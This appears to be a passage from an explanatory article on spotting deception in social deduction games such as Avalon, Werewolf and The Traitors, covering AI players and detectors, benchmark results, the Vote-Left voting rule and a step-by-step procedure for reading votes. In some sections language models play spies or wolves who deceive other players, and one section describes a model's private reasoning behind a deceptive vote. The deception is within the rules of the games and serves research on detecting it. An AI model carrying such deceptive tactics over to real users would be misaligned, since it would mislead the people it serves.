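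GRAIL plays Avalon on the loyal side. The human spies in its training games could play "success", so it should have learned that a successful mission doesn't clear everyone on the team. Its estimates may still be wrong for language-model spies if they pass missions more or less often than people do. Its win rate also depends on its opponents, and fell to 45 per cent against spies using ReCon, a method that prompts a model to consider the other players' perspectives.

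GRAIL approves a team only if it estimates that each member is more likely to be good than evil. This could help spies who let an early mission succeed. After a successful two-player first mission, each player can look more likely to be good than evil even though the pair probably includes a spy. A rule that checks members one by one would approve that pair.

The AVCORP detector does allow for spies who act loyally. Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples that give both an innocent and a guilty explanation of each player's behaviour. Their figures imply that at least 150 of the 1,000 missions in the collection succeeded with a spy on the team. On the 25 synthetic games, the best version of their model matched Claude Opus 5.5 and did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 16. Random guessing would solve about four.

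Spies who let early missions succeed were still hard to identify, even for GPT-5.4, which wrote the reasoning used as training examples without seeing the roles. Its final answer was right in 233 of the 250 games. In several of the 17 failures, the spies had together let a mission succeed to avoid suspicion. GPT-5.4 was right in 133 of the 135 games that the spies won, but in only 100 of the 115 that the loyal side won, as one would expect if successful missions make spies harder to identify.

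These results probably make detection look easier than it is. When two candidate lines of reasoning scored equally well, an AI judge that had been given the roles picked the one closer to the truth. The dialogue is also artificial, because the program that wrote it assigned many deceptive tactics only to spies. On the human games, the best detector got seven answers right, which is no clear improvement on the untrained model's four or eight, depending on the prompt.

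### Voting in a fixed order

A group can also adopt a voting rule that keeps players from gaining trust when they vote against a teammate. Under the Vote-Left rule that Knight proposes for *The Traitors*, everyone votes for the next surviving player in an agreed order, such as alphabetically by first name. If Ann and Ben are both traitors and Ben is next after Ann, she votes for him, but nobody trusts her more for it because a loyal player in her place would do the same.

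Near the end of the game, the threat of being voted out the next day no longer deters traitors from breaking the order. With six players left, two of them traitors, the traitors can both vote for the same loyal player. That player leaves and the traitors murder another at night, which leaves two traitors and two loyal players, so the traitors win before anyone can punish them. Knight therefore has the loyal players switch to random voting once the number of players falls to two more than twice the number of traitors. In a seven-player game with two wolves, the fixed order would last only one day.

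The rule depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone votes at the same time, and the votes are public.
- A fair draw settles the tie when everyone has one vote.
- The group learns each banished player's role, so it knows how many traitors are left.
- All the loyal players follow the rule. Otherwise, their mistakes can hide a traitor's deliberate departure.
- Players care about winning individually. A traitor who cares only about the team may occasionally accept the punishment.

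With 22 players and three traitors, the loyal side wins 25 per cent of the time if everyone votes at random. This falls to 5.5 per cent if the traitors secretly concentrate their votes, but Vote-Left raises it to 22 per cent.

Under Vote-Left, the group learns nothing from votes unless somebody breaks the order, and it ignores whatever it could have learned from discussion. Traitors won 61 per cent of the 89 real seasons that one side won outright, but would win between 66 and 89 per cent of games under Vote-Left at the usual starting sizes. The television show has other rules that Knight leaves out, so this isn't a fair test, but ordinary discussion may well help the loyal players more than a rule that makes their votes uninformative.

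### A reading procedure

For a group that keeps voting normally, a villager can judge a vote against a wolf in six steps:

1. Check that the eliminated player really was a wolf, from a role reveal or a medium you trust.
2. Move the vote to the other main candidate and recount. If the wolf would still have gone and the voter had good reason to expect that, give the vote little weight.
3. Look at what the voter said before most of the village agreed, and whether their earlier votes matched it.
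4. Check who supported the dead wolf. Allow for honest mistakes, especially if the wolf had claimed to be the seer.
5. Adjust everyone's suspicion together, so that the total still matches the number of wolves left. Don't reduce anyone's to zero because of a vote.
6. Reconsider after the next elimination, particularly if the trusted voter led the village to a villager.

The second step usually matters most, because it shows whether the vote could have hurt the wolves. The voter's manner and the accused player's reaction should count for less, since wolves can fake both.

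### What an experimenter can settle

An experimenter who can see the roles can tell whether a voter knowingly voted against a teammate. They can also count how often wolves and villagers vote against teammates, and replay a game with one vote changed to see whether that vote affected the result. A player has to estimate these rates and can't replay the game.

Private reasoning can also show the purpose of a vote. In the game where two wolves pretended to quarrel, the false seer publicly cited a supposed slip as the reason for voting for the villager. The private reason was that the village won't believe a seer who doesn't vote for the player they have accused.

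Ye and colleagues collected explanations like this from 17 experienced players, along with 3,875 votes from 331 games. A researcher could use these records to count how often human wolves voted against their partners and to separate attempts to gain trust from votes cast for other reasons. Ibraheem and colleagues also recorded public votes and roles in their 44 games, which would allow the same count but wouldn't show why players voted as they did.
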